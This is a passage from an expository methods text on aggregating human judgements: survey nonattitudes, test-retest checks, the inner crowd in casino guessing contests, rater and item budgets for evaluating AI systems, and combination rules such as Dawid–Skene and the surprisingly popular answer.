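The cancelling also depends on people without an opinion being equally likely to say yes or no. Smith reviews evidence that they favour some answers over others. They may choose the middle of a scale because it seems safe, say yes more often than no, or guess which answer the interviewer would approve of. Suppose 30% of people have a settled opinion and only 40% of them favour the proposal, while 60% of everyone else says yes out of politeness. The poll then shows 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 54% support, even though most people with a settled opinion don't favour the proposal.

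People also work out a meaning for questions they don't understand. In studies that Smith describes, 26% to 31% of a national sample gave opinions on two extremely obscure laws, and 33% of people around Cincinnati took sides on a law that didn't exist. One of the obscure laws, the Monetary Control Act, concerned bank regulation, but many respondents seem to have supported it because they assumed from the name that it would reduce inflation. Such people would probably give the same answer a month later, so a retest would make them seem to have a settled view of the law.

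Random answers do less harm when the question has a correct answer. If 30% of people know it and the rest guess between two options, 65% of answers will be right on average, and the majority in a large vote is almost certain to be right. The majority will be wrong only if something misleads the guessers so badly that fewer than 29% of them choose correctly. On a question of value, a guess adds no information about what anyone wants.

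### Telling a divided public from an undecided one

Suppose two towns each poll their residents on building a bypass, and both split evenly. In one town everybody has a firm view, while in the other nobody has thought about it and people answer at random. If the towns poll the same residents again, both will get roughly 50% again, but nearly everyone in the first town will repeat their answer, compared with only about half in the second. The first town needs a compromise or a vote. In the second, a council that treated the 50% in favour as support would be relying on people who might say the opposite next month.

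Self-agreement near 50% can also mean that people understand the question but are equally drawn to both answers. Converse considered this possibility for the private business question and called it absurd, since the wording would have had to leave a large part of the public perfectly torn while everyone else was certain. In a footnote, he suggested making the proposal slightly more or less attractive, which should sway people who are torn but leave people with no opinion answering at random. In the undecided town, the council could test this by asking again with the bypass at half the cost.

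People with no opinion and people who are unsure also differ in education and political interest. Some surveys in Converse's series let people say either that they had no opinion or that they were not sure and it depended. Of those who took neither side in 1956, about 60% had no opinion and 34% were unsure. Smith found that on the power and housing question, 23% of the unsure group had been to college, compared with 4% of those with no opinion. The unsure group was also more interested in politics. Discarding both kinds of answer therefore excludes people who may have thought about the question harder than most.

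### Deciding whether to pool the answers

The easiest first check is to ask some of the respondents the same question again, using the same wording. If nearly everyone repeats their answer, the group answer isn't just random, although it may still rest on a misunderstanding or depend on the wording. If self-agreement is close to chance, pooling more answers will mostly produce a more precise 50%. If self-agreement is in between, more than two answers per person are needed, because a mixture of people with firm answers and people who are guessing can produce the same results as a group in which everyone leans slightly the same way.

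The next step is to change how the researcher asks the question without changing its substance. The researcher can reword it, change the order of the questions, or show options side by side instead of one at a time. In the retest, a random half of the people get the original version again and the other half get the new one. If 80% repeat their answer with the original version and 79% with the new one, the change hardly matters. If the second figure is 60%, much of the answer comes from how the researcher asked.

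Asking the same people both versions of a question shows how many of them change their answer, which comparing separate groups does not. If support is 10 points higher in the group given one wording, that wording may have moved 10% of people toward support, or moved 30% toward it and 20% away. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) make a similar argument against relying on separate groups. They tested four types of moral framing on the same people, and their results strengthened the evidence that some moral judgements are unreliable.

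The researcher should then offer "no opinion" as an explicit choice. Smith reports that an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 survey that asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know when the interviewer didn't mention that option, and 22.4% said so when the interviewer offered it. But some people say "don't know" because they are shy, want privacy or hope to finish sooner, so some of the extra 18 points may be people who do have an opinion. Offering "I can see both sides" as a separate choice helps, as does giving these options to only a random half of the sample. The researcher can then see whether the balance between the two sides changes when people without a view can opt out.

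Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose similar checks for the human preference labels used to train AI systems, arguing that some of these labels may not reflect any opinion. They recommend excluding such labels or giving them less weight, and improving the question when people seem to be constructing their preferences on the spot.

If answers stay the same when the question is repeated and when it is reworded, pooling them is reasonable, and the share of people with no opinion should be reported with the result. "Of the 40% who had a view, 70% were in favour" is much more informative than "58% were in favour", although both could describe the same public. If individuals waver but the average stays the same under every reasonable wording, pooling still works, because the wavering is ordinary occasion noise around each person's underlying leaning, whether or not others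 share it. If the average changes with the wording, the researcher should report the result for each version, or choose the version closest to the decision people will face and explain the choice. For example, a hospital choosing between two treatment policies has reason to prefer side-by-side judgements, since it must compare the policies anyway. If most people have no view at all, it is better to report that, or to give them information and time to think before asking again.

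## How many people to ask, and whether to ask them twice

A researcher with a fixed budget can ask more people or ask each person more than once. To compare two things, such as two translation systems, the researcher can also add more questions. Each option reduces a different part of the error.

| Purchase | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More people | Personal bias and occasion noise | Shared bias |
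| More answers from each person | Occasion noise | Personal bias and shared bias |
| More questions | The luck of which questions came up, and occasion noise | Judges' lasting preferences, and shared bias |

Suppose n people each answer one question t times, far enough apart for their occasion noise to be independent. The earlier error formula then becomes

E = μ² + τ²/n + σ²/(nt)

Increasing n shrinks both of the last two terms, while increasing t shrinks only the last one. If every answer costs the same, it is therefore better to ask a new person than to ask someone again, unless personal bias is zero. How much better depends on τ² and σ².

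### One person's guesses in the casino contests

The largest body of evidence comes from the Dutch casino contests, which collected almost 1.2 million guesses. Players guessed how many objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass, which held imitation pearls in 2013, pearls and diamonds in 2014, and casino chips in 2015. Each contest ran for seven weeks, and visitors could guess at a terminal in the casino or online.

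| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 369,260 | 388,352 | 407,622 |
| True number of objects | 12,564 | 23,363 | 22,186 |
| Arithmetic mean of the guesses | 74,936 | 104,209 | 224,278 |
| Error of the arithmetic mean | +496% | +346% | +911% |
| Geometric mean of the guesses | 10,168 | 15,986 | 41,278 |
| Error of the geometric mean | −19% | −32% | +86% |

The geometric mean, the average on a logarithmic scale, was closer to the truth than 90% of individual guesses in 2013 and 84% in 2014, but only about half in 2015.

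About 60,000 players a year guessed more than once. To see whether averaging a player's own guesses helped, van Dolder and van den Assem divided each guess by the true number, took the logarithm, and squared it. The averages were:

| Year | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.12 | 2.73 | 2.47 |
| 2014 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.50 |
| 2015 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 2.96 |

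A squared error of 3.12 on this scale means being wrong by a factor of almost six, and 2.47 means a factor of just under five. Averaging a player's own guesses helped in every year, but averaging the first guesses of two different players would have helped much more. In 2013, it would have reduced the squared error to about 1.6.

Further guesses from the same player added little accuracy. Averaging five guesses from one player was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.4 to 1.7 different players, depending on the year and the sample. By extrapolation, averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one player would be only as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 different players.

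Some of that benefit came from learning, since second guesses were more accurate than first ones. Players could discuss their guesses with each other, and they may also have found better ways to estimate. When van Dolder and van den Assem averaged each player's guesses in random order to remove the effect of learning, averaging unlimited guesses from one person was worth only as much as averaging single guesses from 1.46 to 1.57 people.

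### The limit on what repeats are worth

The error formula explains why there is a limit. Averaging unlimited answers from one person removes all the occasion noise and leaves a squared error of μ² + τ². Averaging one answer from each of n people leaves μ² + (τ² + σ²)/n. Setting the two equal, the shared bias cancels and

n = (τ² + σ²)/τ² = 1 + σ²/τ²

If averaging unlimited answers from one person is as accurate as averaging single answers from 1.5 people, the variance of personal bias (τ²) must be twice that of occasion noise (σ²). The measured range of 1.46 to 1.57 people implies a ratio between 1.8 and 2.2. Direct estimates of the two variances gave about the same ratio.

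For a limited number of answers t from one person, the same steps give n = (τ² + σ²)/(τ² + σ²/t). With τ² = 2 and σ² = 1, this closely matches the casino results:

| Guesses from one person | Equivalent number of people, from the formula | Casino result, learning removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | |
| 5 | 1.36 | 1.34 to 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.43 to 1.49 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 1.46 to 1.57 |

A researcher can also find the limit from an ordinary retest, in which many people answer the same question twice. The correlation between their two sets of answers is r = τ²/(τ² + σ²), so asking one person endlessly estimates the public's average answer as accurately as asking 1/r people once each. The moral dilemmas described earlier had an average retest correlation of 0.66, so asking one person endlessly about such a dilemma would be as accurate as asking about 1.5 people once each, much the same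 as in the casinos.

### Waiting before asking again

People who answer again straight away tend to repeat the same mistakes. In the casino contests, the correlation between a person's two guesses was above 0.8 when they made both at the same time, but about 0.5 when they made them several weeks apart. The share of pairs with one guess too high and the other too low also rose, from about 15% to over 25%. The errors in these pairs partly cancel when the two guesses are averaged.

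So averaging helped more when the guesses were further apart. Van Dolder and van den Assem found that the average of two simultaneous guesses typically had a squared error 16% to 18% smaller than that of the individual guesses. For guesses made more than five weeks apart, it was about 30% smaller. They estimated that the temporary part of the link between a person's guesses halves about every eight days, so about an eighth of it remains after 24 days.

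The ratio of personal bias to occasion noise therefore depends on the time between guesses. A mistaken idea that lasts a few days looks like personal bias when the guesses are an hour apart, but like noise when they are a month apart. If the gaps were long enough for all such ideas to fade, asking one person an unlimited number of times would be as good as asking 1.75 to 1.99 people once each, so personal bias would be 1 to 1.3 times as large as noise. Even then, asking two different people would be at least as good.

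Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. Experiments are less clear about the effect of delay. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. One group unexpectedly had to give a second, different answer immediately, and another did so three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 Belgian students. These are the average squared errors, in squared percentage points:

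| Experiment and delay | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In the original experiment, averaging the two guesses improved on the first guess by 47 points without a delay and by 95 with one. In the replication, the improvements were 48 and 50, so waiting brought no benefit by this measure, but it did increase the improvement over the second guess, from 73 to 121.

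The table suggests why the results differ. When the gain is calculated from group averages, as in the casino study, delay raised it from 15% to 22% in the original and from 10% to 16% in the replication. The three-week delay seems to have made the two guesses less alike in both studies. In the replication, though, the delayed second guesses were also much worse than the first ones, which cancelled the benefit for anyone starting from a first guess. The replication's two groups also weren't closely comparable, because the immediate group worked under supervision, while the delayed group answered online and about a quarter of its members didn't come back.

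Waiting between guesses is therefore sensible when there is no hurry, but it isn't worth delaying a decision for. In the casino data, five guesses made within about half a day were at least roughly as good as two guesses made more than six days apart.

### Making the second answer more independent

Asking the same person again can work as well as asking someone new if personal bias is small enough. In the 1930s, the psychologist J. R. Stroop asked people to rank identical-looking weights from lightest to heaviest, and some returned up to 50 times. As Herzog and Hertwig recount in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (2014), the average ranking approached the true order just as quickly as more rankings were added, whether they came from one person or from different people.

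The weights looked the same, so nobody could remember where they had put a particular one. People also seem to have had little lasting tendency to misjudge particular weights. If so, τ² in the formula is close to zero, and there is no limit on what repeats are worth. Herzog and Hertwig found no other study in which repeats did as well as new people, so Stroop's result is a poor guide to questions that draw on what people know or believe.

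When only one person can answer, getting them to think differently the second time may help. Herzog and Hertwig developed a method in which people assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether those reasons make it too high or too low, and then estimate again. In their experiments, this made the errors in the two estimates less alike and increased the gain from averaging.

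However, averaging two guesses can help less if people must first say whether their original guess was too high or too low. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine studies with 8,465 people, who estimated things such as the percentage of survey respondents who preferred cats to dogs. Those who had to choose a direction before guessing again were more likely to make a second guess that was more extreme than their first, in the same direction. This reduced and sometimes reversed the benefit of averaging on most questions, because the right answer wasn't extreme. It helped when the right answer was extreme.

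People who answer a question again from scratch will usually move back towards their own average, even if they don't know whether their first guess was too high or too low. In an example that Gaertig and Simmons simulated, the average of two such guesses beat the first guess 64% of the time. When the second guess was instead made by adjusting the first up or down at random, the average beat the first guess only 44% of the time. Asking people for reasons is therefore safer than asking them whether their first guess was too high or too low.

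People should also average their two estimates instead of choosing between them. Herzog and Hertwig report that people can pick the better estimate more often than chance, but not often enough for choosing to beat averaging. Asking repeatedly can also help with yes-or-no decisions. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* finds that combining several decisions by the same observer improves performance at judging whether two photographs show the same unfamiliar person.

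### Choosing the number of people

If each person answers once, the number needed for a given standard error is

n = (τ² + σ²) / (standard error)²

A small pilot is enough to estimate τ² + σ², because this sum is the variance of different people's answers. If guesses of a suitcase's weight have a standard deviation of 6 kg, averaging 36 people's guesses gives a standard error of 1 kg, and averaging 144 gives 0.5 kg. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 people, 5 with 400, and 2.5 with 1,600.

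Asking more people helps little once the random error is much smaller than the shared bias. On the logarithmic scale, the players' first guesses in 2015 had a variance of about 3.1, and the square of the shared bias was about 0.39. With eight players, the random part of the squared error would have been about equal to the part due to shared bias. With eighty, it would have been a tenth as large, so the other 160,000 or so players hardly improved the result. Similar questions with known answers give an idea of how large the shared bias is.

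Repeats become worthwhile when finding a new person costs much more than getting another answer from someone already taking part. Suppose it costs $20 to recruit and train each person and $2 to get each answer. A budget of $1,320 then pays for 60 people to answer once or 55 to answer twice. With τ² = 2 and σ² = 1, the variance of the average is 3/60 = 0.050 in the first case and 2.5/55 = 0.045 in the second. The best number of answers from each person is

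t = √((cost of recruiting a person / cost of an answer) × σ²/τ²)

Here the formula gives √(10 × 0.5), or about 2.2, so asking each person twice is about right. If recruiting a person cost only as much as one answer, it would give 0.7, and the researcher should ask everyone once.

### More people or more questions

Researchers usually compare two systems, such as two chatbots, on many questions, called items. They commonly have three to five people rate every item, and add items when they need a more precise result. This fails when the raters have lasting preferences for one system, because they bring those preferences to every new item.

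For *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight AI systems sum up 290 Bangla sentences in emojis and three fluent speakers rate every result from 1 to 5. With the usual statistical test, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly, but none did with a test that allowed for other raters having different preferences. One system came first or last depending on which rater they left out.

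When every rater judges every item, the variance of the difference between two systems' average ratings is

2 × (a/raters + b/items + c/(raters × items))

Here a measures how much raters differ in which systems they prefer, b measures how much a system's relative quality varies from item to item, and c covers everything else, including occasion noise. The published results imply that a is about 0.07, b about 0.09 and c about 0.64. Only the first term matters much in the original design, because the other two are tiny with 290 items.

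The study collected 870 ratings of each system. The formula shows what other ways of using the same number would have achieved:

| Raters and sentences | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 raters, all judging the same 290 sentences | 0.22 |
| 10 raters, all judging the same 87 sentences | 0.13 |
| 30 raters, all judging the same 29 sentences | 0.11 |
| 290 raters, all judging the same 3 sentences | 0.25 |
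| 30 raters, each judging 29 different sentences | 0.08 |

The gap between the best and worst systems was 0.34, so a standard error of 0.22 is far too large to rank them. With three raters, even 290,000 sentences would reduce the error only to 0.21. Thirty raters give a much smaller error, and it is smallest when each one judges different sentences, because the 870 ratings then cover 870 sentences instead of 29. The estimate of a comes from only three people, so the figures are rough.

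Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that ranking the systems on 290 sentences with a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 raters. Even that many may be too few. The systems' averages differed by no more than the raters' preferences alone would produce, so there may be no real ranking to find.

Work on machine translation supports rating each item once. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many small studies by sampling from professional translators' ratings. For the same number of ratings, judging each document once gave steadier rankings of the systems than judging half as many documents twice. They also recommend dividing the work equally among raters and giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document, so that no system benefits from a lenient rater. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model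 Ranking* (2026) likewise recommends testing systems on the same items. This allows a paired test, which compares two systems' scores on each item so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

Rating each item once works less well when the aim is to learn how opinion divides on each item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated two systems, one that answered like the human raters and one in which 30% of the answers were random noise. They looked for the design that could tell the two apart with the fewest ratings. For comments rated for toxicity, this took 2,500 ratings, one per comment, when they compared majority votes, but 1,000 when they compared the full spread of answers, with 120 ratings for each of about eight comments.

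*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of this work, concludes that three to five raters per item are often too few, that researchers often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough. This advice applies to measuring the spread of opinion and doesn't justify testing a system on eight comments. The simulation spread the worse system's errors evenly over all comments, but a real system may fail on one kind of comment that a sample of eight would miss.

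The figure of 1,000 ratings also depends on the data and on how different the systems are. With a smaller simulated difference, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found minimum budgets from 200 to 20,000 ratings across seven datasets. These simulations treated each rating as if it came from a new person. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), accounted for the same people having rated whole batches of 20 comments. On the toxicity data, this raised the budget needed to compare majority votes from 500 ratings to 2,500. Researchers who ignore repeated raters therefore tend to plan studies that are too small.

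Spreading a small number of judgments over many judges can also make the result worse if the analysis needs a reliable summary of each judge. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that adding judges made the final ranking worse when there were few comparisons in total, and better when there were many. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) found that when language models do the judging, varying the models and prompts helped most and repeating runs helped least.

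### When to repeat a small part of a study

A few repeat answers can show why people disagree, even if they make the average only slightly more precise. If you have only one answer from each person to each question, as in the English screening records, you can't separate personal bias from occasion noise.

Separating inconsistency within each person from disagreement between people matters when it would change what the researcher does next. Suppose two moderators agree on 75% of messages. If each repeats 76% of their own decisions when shown the same messages again, they already apply much the same standard, but inconsistently, so clearer categories or several judgements per message would help. If each repeats 95%, they consistently apply different standards, so a common rule would help. Where the difference is a legitimate one of opinion, the researcher should instead recruit a representative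 mix of people.

A reasonable rule is to collect a random subset of the answers a second time if the result could change the plan, there is time to wait about three weeks, and a tenth of the budget pays for at least 50 repeats. Using a tenth of the answers for repeats raises the standard error of the average by at most about 5%. Fifty repeats measure self-agreement to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell 76% from 95%. Telling 80% from 90% takes about 200 repeats, which is a tenth of a study of about 2,000 answers. The repeats should cover many people and items, because a few unusual raters could otherwise determine the result.

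If a survey will collect fewer than 500 answers in total, it is usually better to get each answer from a different person. But if people may have no settled view on the question, even a small survey should ask some of them twice.

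## How to combine the answers and test the result

The researcher needs a rule for combining people's answers into one. Each rule rests on an assumption about how people make mistakes, and works badly when that assumption is wrong.

### Mean, median or geometric mean

The arithmetic mean works well when the high guesses and the low guesses are off by similar amounts, but one extreme answer can distort it badly. If nine people guess that a suitcase weighs 20 kg and a tenth types 2,000 by mistake, the mean is 218 kg, while the median is still 20 kg.

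Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime. One student seems to have confused metres with kilometres, and gave answers 1,000 times larger than anyone else's. The researchers removed those answers, but the mean of the first guesses was still far too high:

| Question | Truth | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
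|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of the Swiss-Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Growth in Zurich's population in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |

Across all six questions, the arithmetic mean beat an individual's guess only 21% of the time, while the geometric mean did so 77% of the time. Many students had trouble with the order of magnitude, so most guesses were low and a few were enormous. This pattern is common when people estimate quantities they know little about. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, the logarithms of people's first guesses were consistent with a normal distribution for 84% of the 32 questions.

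The geometric mean suits guesses like these because it relies on errors cancelling as ratios, so that a guess of twice the true number balances a guess of half. It doesn't work if anyone answers zero. The median requires only that as many people guess too high as too low, and almost no outlier changes it much. But it uses less of the information in the answers. If errors follow a normal distribution, the median of about 157 guesses is only as precise as the mean of 100.

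Neither rule removes shared bias. In Zurich both were too low on all six questions, whereas the geometric mean of the casino crowd in 2015 was 86% too high. Lorenz and colleagues point out that with so many reasonable ways to average, researchers have plenty of room to tune the result. A researcher should choose the rule before seeing the correct answer, because one of the three will usually look accurate afterwards.

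### Votes and weights

When a question has only a few possible answers, the simplest rule is to take the most common answer. With two options, this works under the conditions of Condorcet's theorem, but it fails on misleading cases, such as the mammograms that most radiologists misread. A majority vote also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing a tumour is much worse than recalling a woman needlessly, it makes more sense to recall her when, say, two out of five readers are worried.

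If some judges are known to be better than others, their votes can count for more. For a question with two equally likely answers and judges who make independent errors, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The first judge should outvote three of the second, whose weights add up to 1.22. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight. For numerical estimates from unbiased and independent judges, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each judge's errors.

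Weights often make less difference than people expect. With three judges, the best one can overrule the other two only if they are much worse. For example, a judge who is right 90% of the time can overrule the others only if they are right less than 75% of the time.

Measured accuracy is also noisy. Someone whose true accuracy is 80% will typically score between 70% and 90% on a test of 20 questions. Someone who gets all 20 right would get an infinite weight and decide every vote alone. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each person's record keeps the weight finite. Past accuracy is a poor guide if the new questions differ in kind, and weighting makes the combined answer worse if the judges with the best records share a mistake.

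### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the truth

Often nobody has a record of how accurate each observer has been. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the answers alone. They addressed medical records, where several people may have noted the same fact about a patient differently and nobody can check who was right.

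Suppose five readers say whether each of six scans shows a fracture:

| Scan | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The following steps use a simplified version of the algorithm that has a single accuracy for each reader and assumes half the cases have fractures.

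1. Take the majority's answers as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each reader's accuracy by comparing their answers with that guess. A, B and C match it on five scans out of six (83%), and D and E on four (67%).
3. Use these accuracies to work out how likely each answer is. Someone with an accuracy of 5/6 is five times as likely to be right as wrong, and someone with 4/6 is twice as likely. On scan 6, the evidence for a fracture is 5 × 5 = 25 and the evidence against is 5 × 2 × 2 = 20, so the probability of a fracture is 25/45, or 56%.
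4. Estimate the accuracies again, this time giving A and B 56% of the credit for scan 6 and the other three readers 44%. A and B rise to 91%, C falls to 74%, and D and E fall to 57%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In the next round the probability of a fracture on scan 6 rises to 96%, and eventually it reaches almost 100%. A and B finish with an accuracy of 100%, C with 67%, and D and E with 50%. The algorithm's final answer for scan 6 differs from the majority's because the two readers who saw a fracture had agreed with the majority on every other scan.

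The full version estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. If a reader hardly ever misses a fracture but often sees one that isn't there, their "no" is strong evidence and their "yes" is weak evidence. The probability that the true answer to a question is k is proportional to

(how common k is) × (the product, over all judges, of the chance that each would give the answer they gave if k were true)

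On the scans in the table, the full version also overrules the majority on scan 6.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the rules in a simulation where five expert and seven mediocre annotators label 1,500 items, with three labels per item. Majority voting and weighting annotators by reliability each recovered 85.4% of the true labels, while Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7%. When annotators' error rates depended on the true answer, the first two fell to 79.4% and Dawid–Skene to 88.1%.

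The perfect scores for A and B are a warning sign, because six scans are too few to show that someone never makes mistakes. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for these models, notes that the usual fitting method often gives implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's paper. The package uses a Bayesian method by default, partly for this reason.

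A worse problem is that readers can score well only by agreeing with the majority. Suppose none of the six patients has a fracture. Scans 1, 3, 5 and 6 show a harmless line that A and B learned to call a fracture, and some of the others make the same mistake. A sixth reader, F, then joins and correctly says "no" every time. The majority's answers stay the same, so F starts with an accuracy of 50% and finishes with 33%, the lowest of the six. A and B still finish with 100%, although they are wrong about four of the six scans.

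In the simplified version, a score below 50% turns F's "no" into evidence for a fracture. The full version would ignore F, because someone who always says "no" seems to provide no information. Either way, the algorithm gets scan 6 wrong, which a simple majority vote would have got right.

The algorithm makes this mistake because it assumes that judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. It therefore treats agreement between A and B as a sign of skill, when they are repeating the same error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) notes that methods of this kind break down when judges share errors.

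Including some questions with known answers helps. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a collection of labelled videos for testing AI models, researchers held the answers to a trusted subset fixed and used each annotator's error rates on it as starting estimates. If experts had already established that scans 1 and 3 were harmless, A and B would have begun with two known mistakes and F with none.

Dawid–Skene also assumes that every question has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) argues that this makes the method unsuitable when the researcher wants to preserve disagreement. On a question of taste or policy, the method would treat people with minority views as inaccurate.

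### The surprisingly popular answer

A minority sometimes knows something that the majority doesn't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule for finding such minorities from a single question, with no record of anyone's past accuracy. For a yes-or-no question it works like this:

1. Ask each person for their answer.
2. Ask each person what percentage of the others will say yes.
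3. Average these predictions.
4. If more people said yes than the average prediction, choose yes. If fewer did, choose no.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes" because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. They mostly expect everyone to agree with them, while people who know the capital is Harrisburg say "no" but expect most others to get it wrong. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so "no" is more popular than predicted and the rule selects it.

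Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, since people on the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always work, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They compare Philadelphia with a question on which the majority is right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In their model of the two questions, the votes and confidence are identical:

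| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes share predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes share predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

We can tell the two questions apart only by people's predictions of the vote. In the model, people know how many would say yes if the city were the capital and how many would if it were not, but they don't know which is the case. Their predictions therefore fall between the two figures. An answer always gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, so the true answer gets more votes than people predict.

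Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia. On most of the trivia questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the predictions could do little to change the result.

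The researchers chose many of the questions to be misleading. Every question about capitals named the state's largest city, and in pilot tests the majority had been wrong on about half of the trivia questions. The rule has fewer majority errors to correct in an ordinary set of questions. The groups were also small, with 12 to 51 people judging each item. The rule's advantage over picking the answer with the highest average confidence could have been due to chance.

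The rule can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose 90% of people say that astronauts have landed on the Moon, and the average prediction is that 95% will. "No" is then the surprisingly popular answer, because 10% give it and only 5% were expected to. The rule relies on people in the minority having real evidence, but people who believe a false rumour may also expect to be outnumbered. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can find only the answer that best fits the evidence people have, which may be misleading.

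Someone who wants a particular answer to win can cheat by predicting that few people will choose it. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people according to a formula that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions. Predictions are also harder to collect when there are more possible answers. To rank five options, people would in principle have to predict how many others would choose each of 120 possible orders. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) avoids this by asking each person to predict only one top option or one ranking.

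The rule is safest when used as a warning. If an answer gets many more or many fewer votes than people predicted, some of them may know something the others don't, and the researcher can ask people for their reasons.

### When people see each other's answers

Most of these rules work best when people answer independently. To find out what happens when they don't, Lorenz and colleagues put their students in 12 groups of 12. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for being close to the truth. After each round, students saw the group's average for two of the six questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and only their own previous answer for the last two.

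When students saw other people's estimates, the spread narrowed sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The estimates also shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range. On a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 means that half of the estimates were on each side of the truth, these groups scored about one point lower than groups that saw no one else's estimates. Students also became more confident. A manager who consulted such a group would find close agreement and high confidence, with little or no improvement in the answer.

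Individual students probably became more accurate. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall. A later reanalysis of the same data confirmed this. Social influence can therefore make individual members of a group more accurate without improving the average of their answers.

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment, in which 1,360 people recruited online answered questions such as how many sweets were in a jar. Some belonged to networks of 40. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of neighbours, while in centralised networks one person had far more than anyone else. People guessed three times, and those in networks saw their neighbours' average guess before the second and third rounds.

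| Change from first to third guess, decentralised networks | |
|---|---|
| Spread of guesses | −43% |
| Average error of individuals | −23% |
| Error of the group's median | −12% |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% |

People who guessed three times without seeing anyone else's answers improved by only 3%, and their group averages did not improve. The group mean became more accurate in the decentralised networks because people whose first guesses were good tended to change them less, so the others' guesses moved towards theirs.

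In the centralised networks, the result depended on the person in the middle. When that person's first guess pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43%, and when it pulled the other way, the error rose by 19%. Over all the trials, the mean did not reliably improve.

The two experiments differed in size and in the questions they asked. Becker's groups were about three times as large, and simulations based on Lorenz's data suggest that the earlier experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. Lorenz's questions all produced a long tail of high guesses, while more than half of Becker's trials asked for percentages, which didn't. Whether people see all the estimates or only their average probably matters less, since *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found similar gains in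 accuracy either way. Centralisation doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments, because Lorenz's students all had equal access to each other's estimates.

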